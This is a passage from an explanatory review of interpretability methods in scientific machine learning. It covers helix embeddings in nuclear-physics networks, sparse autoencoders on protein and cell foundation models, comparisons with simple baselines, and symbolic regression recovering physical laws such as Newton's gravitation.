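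To see how the network used the helix, the researchers moved a point through the space of components and recorded the predicted binding energy at each position. The prediction rose steadily along the axis of the helix, much like the volume term. The position around the axis accounted for finer differences. For any given number of neutrons, the binding energy per particle peaks at some number of protons and falls off smoothly on either side. A ring can represent this rise and fall, and a helix is a stack of rings. When they stretched the helix, the predictions per particle shifted by a nearly constant amount. When they widened it, the rise and fall became sharper, as it would with a larger fourth term.

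Networks with well-ordered embeddings also predicted unseen nuclei better, although all the networks fitted their training data about equally well. But the networks were trained on different shares of the nuclei, from 10% to 90%, and more data could have improved both the order of the embeddings and the predictions.

The last hidden layer is easier to interpret because the output is a weighted sum of its numbers. Kitouni and colleagues evaluated each known physical term for all the nuclei and looked for components of the layer with a similar pattern. The largest component resembled the volume term. A smaller one alternated between even and odd numbers of protons or neutrons, like the pairing term. A third had a staircase pattern that is absent from the 1935 formula but resembled a correction from the nuclear shell model, which explains why nuclei with certain "magic" numbers of protons or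 neutrons, such as 50 or 82, are unusually stable.

They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits given numbers, to describe two of the components in terms of $Z$ and $N$. Combining the results gave a new formula for the binding energy:

$$E_B = a_1(-0.09 + 10^{-6}Z^2)\big[A + 2.5\sin(0.25 - 0.13N + 0.2Z)\big] + a_2\,0.97^N + b$$

Its typical error was about 4,600 keV, compared with 8,000 keV for the standard formula. The binding energy of a heavy nucleus such as lead-208 is about 1.6 million keV. Searching for a formula directly in the data, with the same number of free parameters, gave much worse results. Kitouni and colleagues fitted $a_1$, $a_2$ and $b$ to the measured energies, so the comparison with the standard formula is fair only if its constants were fitted to the same energies.

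The new formula is also harder to understand. Since $a_1$ is about −88,000, the first part adds roughly 7,900 keV per particle and is recognisably a volume term. But nothing in the theory of nuclei corresponds to the sine wave or to $0.97^N$. Kitouni and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas were not fully interpretable improvements on the human ones.

### How much of the helix is physics

Kitouni and colleagues compared many components with a list of about ten terms they already knew to look for, so some good matches were likely. Some of the terms are also nearly impossible to tell apart. If nuclear sizes are spread evenly between 1 and 300 particles, the volume term $A$ and the surface term $A^{2/3}$ have a correlation of 0.99, so any component that grows with the size of the nucleus will resemble both. The staircase is much better evidence, because few patterns have steps at the magic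 numbers. Comparing the same list with a network trained on shuffled energies would show how often good matches arise by chance.

Another concern is that principal components can contain waves when the data do not. Suppose researchers measure something at three successive moments, on many occasions. The variance is 1 each time, neighbouring moments have a correlation of 0.5, and the first and last moments are uncorrelated. The components are then

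$$(0.5,\ 0.71,\ 0.5), \qquad (0.71,\ 0,\ -0.71), \qquad (0.5,\ -0.71,\ 0.5)$$

The three components account for 57%, 33% and 10% of the variance. The first is a single hump, the second crosses zero once and the third crosses it twice. With more moments, the components become sine waves of increasing frequency, even though nothing in the measurements repeats. Similarity between neighbouring values is enough to produce these waves, and in these networks neighbouring proton numbers have similar embeddings.

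Kitouni and colleagues discuss these "phantom oscillations" and give two reasons to think that their networks' components are meaningful. The networks kept most of their accuracy with only a few components, and smoothness would not produce the even-odd split. A further reason is that a helix needs two components with the same frequency, whereas phantom components usually each have a different one. The best evidence is that changing the helix changed the predictions in an orderly way.

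So the network does use the helix, but the helix need not reflect a property of nuclei. When Kitouni and colleagues trained networks without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the helix disappeared. Those networks still arranged the numbers in a continuous line and predicted unseen nuclei with roughly similar accuracy. The smooth order comes from the data, but the coiling comes from the fitting method, probably because a ring around zero keeps the values in the embeddings small.

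The study found concepts physicists already had in a network trained without them, but it did not find a new one. Kitouni and colleagues hope that the remaining differences between the network and the shell model will yield new corrections, which would be useful for the exotic nuclei in neutron stars that no laboratory can make.

### Proteins and genomes

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Protein language models are trained to predict hidden amino acids in known sequences, and in doing so they learn something about the shape. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, reports that up to 63% of a model's strongest attention weights connect amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. The review adds that this does not prove that the model uses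 structure to make its predictions.

In 2025, Simon and Zou published InterPLM, which used sparse autoencoders to find thousands of interpretable features in the protein model ESM-2. According to Posner and colleagues, some of these features match established concepts such as binding sites and structural motifs. Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA from all domains of life. Its developers also used sparse autoencoders and found features for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, the sites where regulatory proteins attach, and stretches of DNA that viruses left in bacterial genomes.

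All of these concepts were in textbooks before anyone trained the models. Finding them in the models is a useful test of the method, but it taught biologists nothing new about binding sites or viruses. InterPLM went slightly further by using its features to identify annotations missing from protein databases. Each of these annotations adds information about one protein but relies on a concept biologists already had.

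New concepts are harder to recognise, because researchers usually check a feature by comparing it with a database. A feature that matches nothing may be a discovery or meaningless. Existing databases leave room for discoveries. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that, as of 2025, the main catalogue of short functional patterns in proteins from plants, animals and other complex organisms held only about 350, because finding each one takes a lot of laboratory work.

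*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* adapts a protein model to predict the temperature at which nanobodies (small antibody fragments) unfold, then trains an autoencoder on the model's representations. Some of the features associated with high unfolding temperatures correspond to known stabilising factors, such as disulfide bonds, which tie two parts of the chain together. Others point to amino acids that nobody had characterised as stabilising. Finding the known factors makes the new candidates more credible, but only a laboratory test can show whether changing those amino acids changes stability. Experts had to interpret the features by hand, which limits how many they can check.

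### Genes that are active together

The results for models of single cells are weaker. Geneformer and scGPT are foundation models, large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. Each learned from measurements of every gene's activity in about 30 million cells. Biologists would like to extract a map of which genes control which from such models. One approach treats a strong attention weight between two genes as a link on the map.

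However, two genes can be active together without either controlling the other, for instance because a third gene controls both. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested the links against experiments that partly silenced one gene at a time. If a link reflects regulation, silencing one gene should change the activity of the other. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a gene that changed above one that did not, so random guessing scores 0.5.

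| How genes are ranked | Leukaemia cells (K562) | Retinal cells (RPE1) |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Correlation with the silenced gene | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Variance of each gene's activity | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The last method predicted best in both cell types, even though it ranks genes in the same order whichever gene the researchers silenced. It does well because genes with variable activity are more likely to change. In the leukaemia cells, combining attention with such simple properties of genes gave no better predictions than the properties alone. In the retinal cells, attention predicted better than correlation, so it contains some information that correlation misses in at least one cell type.

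Kendiukhov also tested whether Geneformer uses the attention weights that look most like regulation. The model has 324 attention heads, each with its own set of weights. Switching off the 50 heads that best matched a database of known regulation lowered the score only from 0.704 to 0.701, which could be due to chance. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but statistically clear drop. The heads that resembled regulation did strongly influence the model's output, but apparently the model doesn't use them to predict which genes a silenced gene affects.

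Attention is only one part of the model, so Kendiukhov (2026) looked at the representations themselves in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*. He trained an autoencoder on each of Geneformer's 18 layers and obtained 82,525 features. Just over half matched at least one entry across five biological databases, compared with 31% for scGPT. One Geneformer feature, for example, responds to genes involved in copying and repairing DNA.

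He mistakenly describes the total as the number of biological concepts in the model. He gave each of the 18 autoencoders 4,608 features, for 82,944 in all, and the total is that number minus the 419 features that were never active. It mainly reflects the size he chose for the autoencoders, and a larger size would probably have produced more "concepts".

A removal test gives better evidence that some features affect the model's output. Kendiukhov set 50 well-annotated features in one layer to zero, one at a time, and ran the remaining layers. The output typically changed 2.4 times as much for genes related to the feature as for other genes. The same test on scGPT found no such difference, possibly because he had to replace the real gene activities with a constant.

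To look for regulation, he used cells in which researchers had silenced one of 48 transcription factors. The features usually responded, but the responding features matched the factor's known target genes for only 3 of the 48. With autoencoders trained on more kinds of tissue, the number rose to 5, none of them among the original 3. That looks more like chance than like a partial map of regulation. The database of known targets is incomplete, which may explain some of the failures, but it would have to be missing a great deal to explain a result this low.

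### Simple models that predict as well

If the models had learned how genes control each other, they should be good at predicting what happens when someone alters a gene. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep networks with deliberately simple methods. In one dataset, researchers had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes together. The networks trained on all the single changes and half of the pairs, and then predicted the other half. The simplest serious competitor adds up the two single effects:

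$$\hat y = y^A + y^B - y^{\varnothing}$$

Here $y^A$ and $y^B$ are the measured activities after each single change, on a logarithmic scale, and $y^{\varnothing}$ is the activity in unaltered cells. This formula uses no data on pairs, yet every network had a substantially larger error. The formula can't predict interactions, which are pairs with a surprising joint effect, but the networks were no better at finding them than a method that always predicts no change.

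A second test concerned genes that nobody had altered in the training data. The competitor was a linear model:

$$\hat Y = GWP^{\top} + b$$

The model represents each measured gene with ten numbers, stored in $G$, and each altered gene with ten numbers, stored in $P$. The weights $W$ combine them, and $b$ is each gene's average activity over the training data. None of the deep networks consistently beat this model, or even $b$ alone.

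The linear model can also be used to test the representations separately from the networks. When Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues took $G$ from scGPT or another foundation model, scFoundation, its predictions were better than the plain average. So the representations contain useful information, but not consistently more than the linear model could get from the training data alone. Taking $P$ from experiments that altered genes in another type of cell gave the best predictions. Data on interventions were more useful for predicting interventions than data on millions of undisturbed cells, as Pearl's ladder of causation would suggest.

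In reply, Miller and colleagues argue in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* that the comparison's negative results come largely from the metrics, not the models. Workshop slides from the research laboratory EMBL (2025) call for metrics that clearly separate a positive control from a negative one. If a metric gives a very good prediction and an uninformative one nearly the same score, it can't show that a model has learned anything.

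Popular metrics can indeed give high scores to methods that don't distinguish between experiments. Suppose altering almost any gene stresses the cell and activates the same 50 stress genes. A method that always predicts this average response will correlate well with every experiment. *Systema*, by Viñas Torné and colleagues, addresses this by measuring how well a method predicts the ways each alteration's effect differs from the others. But it too reports that simple averages performed about as well as scGPT and two other networks on the usual task, across ten datasets.

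The dispute is not over. Better metrics may well show that the networks beat an uninformative average, but the additive formula and the linear model are harder to beat because both use information about the particular genes. The original comparison was also limited to four datasets, all from cell lines grown in laboratories. The 2026 review of representation learning, which shares an author with the original comparison, concludes from several recent studies that existing foundation models often do not outperform simpler approaches.

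### Different features from the same network

An autoencoder is also fitted, starting from random weights, so a second one trained on the same network may find different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on language models, changing only the random seed. The order of the features is arbitrary, so they found the best one-to-one matching between the features in each pair. They counted a feature as shared if its incoming and outgoing weights both closely resembled its partner's. For a small model, Pythia 160M, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% for a larger autoencoder trained on the larger Llama 3 8B.

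Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to something else. So a single autoencoder can miss an interpretable feature. Among nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. An older type of autoencoder, which uses the penalty in the objective above, was more consistent than TopK, the type Kendiukhov used on the cell models. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as one useful way to divide up a representation, rather than as a list of what the network uses.

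Later work makes this instability look less serious. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) estimated how likely each feature is to have a similar counterpart in another autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the representation and preserve the model's predictions. Individual unstable features mattered little, and most responded to rare, superficial properties of the text. But together they covered a small set of directions that did reappear, which each autoencoder divided into features differently. The botanist's leaves had the same ambiguity, because they could be described by length and width or by size and elongation. Researchers can therefore trust that something in those directions matters, even if they can't yet trust any particular name for it.

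Even a feature that reappears may not reflect anything the network learned, because untrained networks can also produce features that look meaningful. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced all the weights of language models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. They had an AI model describe each feature, then tested whether the description could predict where the feature was active. In many cases, especially for the larger models, the descriptions predicted this about as well as they did for the trained network.

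The features probably come from the text. Most words are rare, and a random network scrambles them but preserves their differences, so an autoencoder can recover single words. Heap and colleagues found evidence of this by checking which words activated each feature. In the random networks, each feature stayed tied to one word or a few. In the later layers of trained networks, features responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but the usual scores don't show this difference.

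Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. They built representations of 100 numbers from 3,200 features, of which about 20 were active at a time. Most features were rare, as in real data. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, and rare features, which might include the most interesting discoveries, are the most likely to be missing.

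The researchers also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' weights at or near their random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and their features worked about as well for editing the model's output. So even a successful intervention on a feature doesn't prove that the autoencoder has found one of the network's own concepts.

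These tests used language models or artificial data, so their results may not hold in biology. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work on networks that play chess, where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. In a protein model, the counterpart of a single word is a single amino acid. An autoencoder could easily find a feature that responds to every cysteine even if the model's weights were random, but it would be hard to get a feature that marks binding sites made up of many different amino acids. Before testing a feature in the laboratory, biologists can check whether it depends on what the model learned by training several autoencoders on the protein model and several on a copy with random weights.

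## Turning a network into an equation or a small model

Researchers can replace all or part of a network with something small enough to read directly, either a formula or a second network with only a few units. They then don't have to name the original network's features. Kitouni and colleagues tried this with nuclear binding energies, and their formula fitted well but was hard to understand. The approach has worked better when researchers designed the network, before fitting it, so that its parts matched the parts of the problem.

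### Searching for a formula

Linear regression fixes the shape of a formula and adjusts its coefficients. Symbolic regression also varies the shape. The analyst supplies the inputs, the numbers the formula should reproduce from them, and a list of permitted operations, such as addition and division. Most programs then imitate natural selection. They generate many formulas at random, keep the ones that fit best, and alter and recombine those to make new ones.

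A longer formula can almost always fit slightly better, so the program has to balance accuracy against length. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, give each formula a score by comparing it with the next simpler one:

$$\text{score} = -\frac{\Delta \log(\text{error})}{\Delta\,\text{complexity}}$$

Suppose the force between two particles is 16.0 at a distance of 1, 4.1 at a distance of 2 and 0.9 at a distance of 4. If complexity is the number of constants, variables and operations in a formula, the best formulas of four shapes are:

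| Formula | Complexity | Average error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.1$ | 1 | 5.03 | – |
| $16/r$ | 3 | 2.33 | 0.38 |
| $16/(r \times r)$ | 5 | 0.067 | 1.78 |
| $16.1/(r \times r) - 0.1$ | 7 | 0.060 | 0.05 |

The last formula has the smallest error, but it is hardly better than the third, which has by far the highest score.

The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the number of inputs and operations, so searching directly for a formula that fits a large dataset is infeasible. Cranmer and colleagues give the example of an outcome that depends on 100 moments in time, with five measurements at each. The true relation applies one function, $g$, to each moment, adds up the results and applies another function, $f$, to the total. If there are a billion candidates for each function, the search has to consider $10^{18}$ combinations. But if a network with this structure has already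 learned $f$ and $g$ as separate parts, a program can search for each function separately and consider only two billion candidates in total. It also has fewer inputs to handle, because $g$ depends on only five numbers.

### When a network's messages are forces

Cranmer and colleagues design a network whose parts match the structure of the problem and train it as a whole. They then run symbolic regression on each part and replace the part with the resulting formula. Finally, they refit the formulas' constants to the original data so that errors from the separate searches don't add up.

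For particles that push and pull on each other, they use a graph network, which contains two smaller networks:

$$\hat a_i = \phi_v\Big(x_i,\ \sum_{j \neq i}\phi_e(x_i, x_j)\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ lists the properties of particle $i$, such as its position and mass, and $\hat a_i$ is its predicted acceleration. The first network, $\phi_e$, takes a pair of particles and produces a list of numbers called a message. The second, $\phi_v$, takes the sum of the messages to a particle and predicts its acceleration. Forces between pairs of particles add up in the same way in Newton's mechanics. But the design doesn't require the messages to be forces. In the standard version each message contains 100 numbers, while a force in three dimensions needs only three.

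Shortening the messages solves this problem, at least in theory. Suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, and ignore their masses. With one neighbour, $\phi_v$ has to turn the message $e_1$ into the force $F_1$. With two neighbours, it has to turn the sum of the messages into the sum of the forces:

$$\phi_v(e_1+e_2) = F_1+F_2 = \phi_v(e_1)+\phi_v(e_2)$$

So $\phi_v$ has to be linear. If a message has as many numbers as the force has components, each number must be a weighted sum of those components. If it has 100 numbers, some can have no effect on the output of $\phi_v$, and these may vary more than the rest.

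Cranmer and colleagues tested this on simulated particles with known forces. They compared the standard network with a "bottleneck" version, limited to two or three numbers per message, and with a version that penalises large messages. They then took the numbers that varied most and measured how much of their variance the true forces explained:

| Network | Charged particles in 3D: prediction error | Variance explained by forces | Gravity in 2D: prediction error | Variance explained by forces |
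|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.2 | 1% | 1.6 | 0.4% |
| Bottleneck | 0.99 | 98% | 1.6 | 99% |
| Penalty | 0.94 | 0.2% | 1.2 | 99% |

For gravity, the standard and bottleneck networks had the same error, but the forces were easy to find in only one of them. For charged particles, the network with the lowest error had no visible forces in its messages. Prediction accuracy was therefore no guide to whether a search inside the network would succeed. The penalty usually worked well for springs and gravity, but it failed for charged particles in both two and three dimensions.

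When the messages did contain forces, symbolic regression often recovered the right law. One simulated force was zero up to a distance of 2 and then grew with the square of the distance. For this force, the program found

$$\phi_{e,1} \approx \begin{cases}0.15\,r\,\Delta y + 0.19\,r\,\Delta x & \text{if } r>2\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\ -\ 0.038$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the horizontal and vertical distances between the particles. The cutoff and the growth with distance are both correct. The mixture of $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ arises because the network can measure a force along any pair of axes, an ambiguity like that of the botanist's leaves. Here it is harmless, since it doesn't affect how the force depends on distance.

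### A formula for dark matter

In these tests, Cranmer and colleagues knew the answer. They also tried a problem without a known formula, using a detailed simulation of the universe with 215,854 clumps of dark matter, called halos. The task was to predict how much denser than average the matter around a halo is, from the properties of nearby halos. The penalised network's messages seemed to contain only one informative number, and symbolic regression gave

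$$\hat\delta_i = C_1+\frac{e_i}{C_2+C_3M_i}, \qquad e_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{C_4+M_j}{C_5+(C_6\,|r_i-r_j|)^{C_7}}$$

Here $\hat\delta_i$ is the predicted excess density at halo $i$, each $M$ is a mass, each $r$ is a position and the $C$'s are constants. Neighbours count for more if they are heavy and close, which makes physical sense. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed formula that added up all the mass within a fixed distance. The new formula has seven adjustable constants and the hand-designed one has three, so some of the improvement may come from the extra flexibility. A similar formula that uses the halos' speeds instead of their masses had an error of 0.120, and it could be useful because astronomers can observe speeds more directly than masses.

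The formula also worked better than the network on halos unlike those in the training data. Cranmer and colleagues removed the densest 20% of halos, trained a new network on the rest, and got a formula of the same form from it. On the kind of halos used in training, the network had an error of 0.063 and the formula 0.081. On the dense halos, the network's error more than doubled to 0.142, while the formula's rose only to 0.089. The formula had lost some detail but kept the part of the relation that still held outside the training data. Whether the formula holds for real dark matter depends on how good the simulation is.

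### Newton's law from the solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the method to the actual solar system. They used the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, and trained a graph network on 30 years of their positions at half-hour intervals. The network received no masses and no physical constants, but the researchers built in or encouraged a good deal else:

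- Bodies interact only in pairs, and the forces on each body add up.
- A force depends only on the distance and direction between two bodies and on one fixed, adjustable number for each body.
- The two bodies in a pair exert equal and opposite forces on each other (Newton's third law).
- A body's acceleration is the total force on it divided by its adjustable number, which therefore acts as its mass (Newton's second law).
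- The law is the same in every direction. The researchers encouraged this by rotating the whole system at random during training.
- Distances and forces are on logarithmic scales, which helps the network to handle both moons and planets.
- The law is a short formula made of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions.

These assumptions leave little to discover. Turning the system around the line between two bodies changes nothing about the pair, so it cannot change the force either, and the force has to lie along that line. Only its strength remains unknown, as a function of two masses and a distance. The search program tested more than 100 million formulas, and the one with the highest score was Newton's:

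$$F = -\frac{G\,M_1M_2}{r^2}$$

The minus sign means that the bodies attract each other. $G$ is a constant, which the program also estimated accurately. When Lemos and colleagues used the formula to calculate orbits for the three years after the training data, it was more accurate than the network it came from, whose orbits started to drift after several months.

The formula also improved the estimates of the masses. In the original network, they were off by 9.1% on average. After the researchers replaced the force network with Newton's formula and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%. The worst estimates were for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as Venus, which has no moon. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration:

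$$a_1 = \frac{F}{M_1} = -\frac{G\,M_2}{r^2}$$

The orbit of Venus gives the mass of the Sun, but the mass of Venus can be inferred only from how Venus disturbs other bodies. Fitting the orbit of Venus alone more precisely would not determine the planet's mass.

The data were also unusually favourable. They came from NASA's Horizons service, which calculates positions from equations of motion that astronomers have adjusted to fit observations. Those equations include gravitation, so the network learned from smooth curves that Newton's law had helped produce. Lemos and colleagues present the study as validating their method on a known law. They argue that no method can discover a law without some assumptions, and that scientists should treat the resulting formulas as candidates to test in further experiments.

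### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network would learn Newton's mechanics without being given any of it. They trained a transformer, the general design behind most language models, with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system was a sequence of positions of a star and up to ten planets, and the network was trained to predict the next position. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a method that assumes the planets don't move.

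The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. They gave it the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. In a larger test with simulated systems, they took five random samples of its force predictions and ran symbolic regression on each. None of the results resembled Newton's law. Two of them were

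$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)), \qquad F \propto \sin\Big(r+8569.2+\frac{1}{m_1}\Big)$$

and three of the five did not contain the distance at all. As a control, Vafa and colleagues used a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted each force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on its predictions gave Newton's law all five times.

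Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample, but all five samples came from one fitted network, which computes a single function. More likely, no short formula describes that function, so the program returned whichever poor fit suited each sample. The network would still not have learned Newton's law, but the strange formulas wouldn't be laws that it uses.

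The larger test was also harder than it looks, because of the problem Lemos and colleagues had with Venus. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but its orbit around a much heavier star is almost the same whatever that mass is. The mass can be inferred only from how far the planet moves the star. Even Jupiter moves the Sun by only about 0.005 times the Earth-Sun distance, and the network received positions in steps of about 0.014 times that distance. Even a network that had learned Newton's mechanics perfectly could not have worked out the masses of most planets from such data. The control method received the masses directly.

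Vafa and colleagues took steps that reduce this problem. They included two true forces from each test system in the additional training, which is enough to calculate the rest using the inverse-square law. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably. Symbolic regression on its predictions gave $F \propto m_1/e^r$, which is also wrong. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the planets' masses didn't matter. The negative result therefore seems sound, although the five formulas are not the best evidence for it.

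This result is also less surprising than it sounds. The simulated planets do not affect each other, so each follows an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler had found before Newton was born. A network that can continue an ellipse at the right speed can predict every position without computing a force.

### The inductive bias probe

A formula search can test for a law only if the analyst has the right inputs and operations to express it. Vafa and colleagues therefore developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe, which examines how a network generalises from a few examples of a new task. The analyst first specifies the state, the facts that should determine every answer if the theory is right. For a planet and its star, these are their masses, relative position and relative velocity.

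The simplest example is a walker on a line with five positions. The network sees only the moves, which are left, right or stay. A walker who starts at position 1 and goes right, right and left ends up at position 2, and so does one who goes right and then stays. The two sequences have the same state. The analyst invents a task by assigning 0 or 1 to each position at random, trains the network further on 100 examples, and records its answers for other sequences. After doing this for 100 invented tasks, the analyst calculates two probabilities:

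$$P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{same state}), \qquad P(\text{different answers} \mid \text{different states})$$

A network that always gives the same answer would do perfectly on the first and fail on the second. Vafa and colleagues rescaled both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They tested several kinds of network on the walker and on the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of the pieces:

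| Network and task | Legal moves | Same state, same answer | Different state, different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, walker | 100% | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| LSTM (an older design), walker | 100% | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, Othello | 99.9% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without initial training, Othello | – | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The transformer almost always chose legal moves, but its generalisations often did not depend on the state. In Othello, the initial training on millions of games did not improve either score. Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason when they trained another type of network to reconstruct the board. This network often got pieces wrong, but the board it produced usually allowed the same next moves as the real one. To predict the next move, a network only needs information about which moves are possible.

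For orbits, the invented tasks have numbers as answers, so the probe uses the average squared difference between the network's answers for two sequences, $x_i$ and $x_j$:

$$\hat I(x_i,x_j) = -E_D\big[(\hat m_D(x_i)-\hat m_D(x_j))^2\big]$$

Here $\hat m_D$ is the network after further training on the invented dataset $D$. The researchers made 100 such datasets and compared the network's results with those of a model given the state directly. If the network generalised from the state, the results would agree. Instead, the network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

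A network with a low score may still have learned something about the state from its initial training. When Vafa and colleagues trained the Othello transformers to predict which player had more pieces on the board, the one with initial training was right 95.6% of the time and the one without it 75.4%. So the initial training had taught the network something useful about the board that the probe's random tasks did not reveal. Across network types, though, higher probe scores correlated with better performance on three tasks such as predicting who had more pieces, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97. The probe also can't discover an unknown theory, because the analyst has to specify the state in advance.

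In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave 450 positions of a planet, with the force at ten of them, to three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did not say that the numbers were forces. Newton's law was certainly in the training texts of all three models, but most of their predictions were poor. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and these models are now well out of date.

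Taken together, the two studies of planetary motion suggest that built-in structure matters, but they differ in too many other ways to prove it:

| | Lemos and colleagues | Vafa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One solar system, with bodies that affect each other | Millions of simulated systems, with planets that do not |
| Network predicts | Accelerations | Positions |
| Built-in mechanics | Forces between pairs, second and third laws | None |
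| Formula search uses | The force network inside the model | Force predictions after further training |

A better experiment would train both types of network on the same data to predict the same quantity, then add the assumptions one at a time.

### Particles in a plasma and choices in a brain

Rediscovering Newton's law shows that the method can work, but not that it can teach scientists anything new. *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2025), by Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues, comes closer to showing that. A dusty plasma is an electrically charged gas with tiny solid particles floating in it. The researchers filmed the particles in three dimensions and fitted a model with separate parts for the forces between particles, the forces from their surroundings and the drag of the gas. The model explained more than 99% of the variance in the particles'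 accelerations.

They did not build Newton's third law into the model, because it does not apply to the particles alone. Charged atoms stream past the particles and collect behind each one, so one particle can attract another that repels it. The streaming atoms account for the difference between the two forces. The model learned these unequal forces accurately. It also provided two independent estimates of each particle's mass, and their agreement is a valuable check when nobody knows the true law.

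The learned forces contradicted two common assumptions. A particle's charge depended on its size in a more complicated way than the proportional relation theorists had often assumed, and the dependence changed with the conditions in the plasma. The distance over which the plasma shields a charge varied with particle size, although theorists had assumed it was the same for all particles. The researchers learned something about nature that they had not put into the model, though they discovered no new concepts, since they already knew what charge and shielding were.

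Psychologists have an additional problem, because they don't know which quantities a brain keeps track of. They often study learning by letting people or animals choose repeatedly between options that sometimes give a reward. In a standard model, the learner stores a value $v$ for each option and updates it after trying it:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v+\alpha\,(R-v)$$

The reward $R$ is 1 or 0, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the step size. With a learning rate of 0.2, a reward raises a value of 0.5 by 0.1, but a value of 0.9 by only 0.02. The model's graph of the change against the current value is always a straight line.

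In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) let the data determine the shape of that graph. A recurrent network's memory consists of numbers it passes from each step to the next. Their networks had only one to four units. Across six well-studied tasks, these networks often predicted the choices of individual people and animals better than the standard models, and about as well as much larger networks.

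Researchers can understand a network with one unit without a formula, by graphing how its single number changes after each choice and reward. If the graph is curved where the standard model's is straight, the speed of learning depends on what the learner currently prefers. If a network with two units predicts as well as one with a hundred, two quantities, updated after each choice, are enough to account for the choices in that dataset. The brain may still produce those choices in some other way, and a longer experiment might reveal a third quantity.

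### How much structure to build in

Posner and colleagues doubt that researchers can extract explanatory structure from a network after training, and they cite the result of Vafa and colleagues as their starkest evidence. They want networks made of reusable mechanisms, where a mechanism is a set of entities and a rule for how they change. In the solar system, the entities are bodies with masses, and the rule is the law of gravitation. On their account, a good explanation covers as many observations as possible with as few mechanisms as possible.

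A formula alone does not meet this standard. Posner and colleagues mention a classic example from philosophy, in which the angle of the sun lets one calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, or the height from the shadow. Either formula would fit equally well in symbolic regression, but the pole explains the shadow and not the other way round.

But built-in structure can also limit what researchers discover. If Yu and colleagues had imposed the third law, as Lemos and colleagues did, their model could not have represented the unequal forces in the plasma. Similarly, the solar system network could not have learned about drag, for example, because its forces do not depend on velocity. Sharkey and colleagues hope that networks used for microscope AI will find predictors nobody expected, which also depends on leaving the networks some freedom.

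An equation based on a wrong assumption can still fit the data. In 1894, the astronomer Asaph Hall tried to account for an unexplained slow turning of Mercury's orbit by changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravity from 2 to about 2.00000016. The change fitted Mercury's orbit, but the real explanation was general relativity, which does not describe gravity as a force between pairs of bodies. A program that searches only for force laws could make the same mistake.

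The two sides disagree partly because they are talking about different stages of research. When scientists already know a system's parts and roughly how they interact, they lose little by building that knowledge into the model, and the results so far suggest that they gain a lot. When they don't, as in most of biology, building in the wrong structure could be worse than building in none. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation like a statistical estimate, with a margin of error and explicit alternatives to test it against. One useful alternative is a flexible network fitted to the same data. If it predicts new cases much better than the structured model, the structure has left something out. The tiny recurrent networks passed this test when they matched larger ones. The test can't detect every wrong assumption, because a flexible network may need more data than the researchers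 have.

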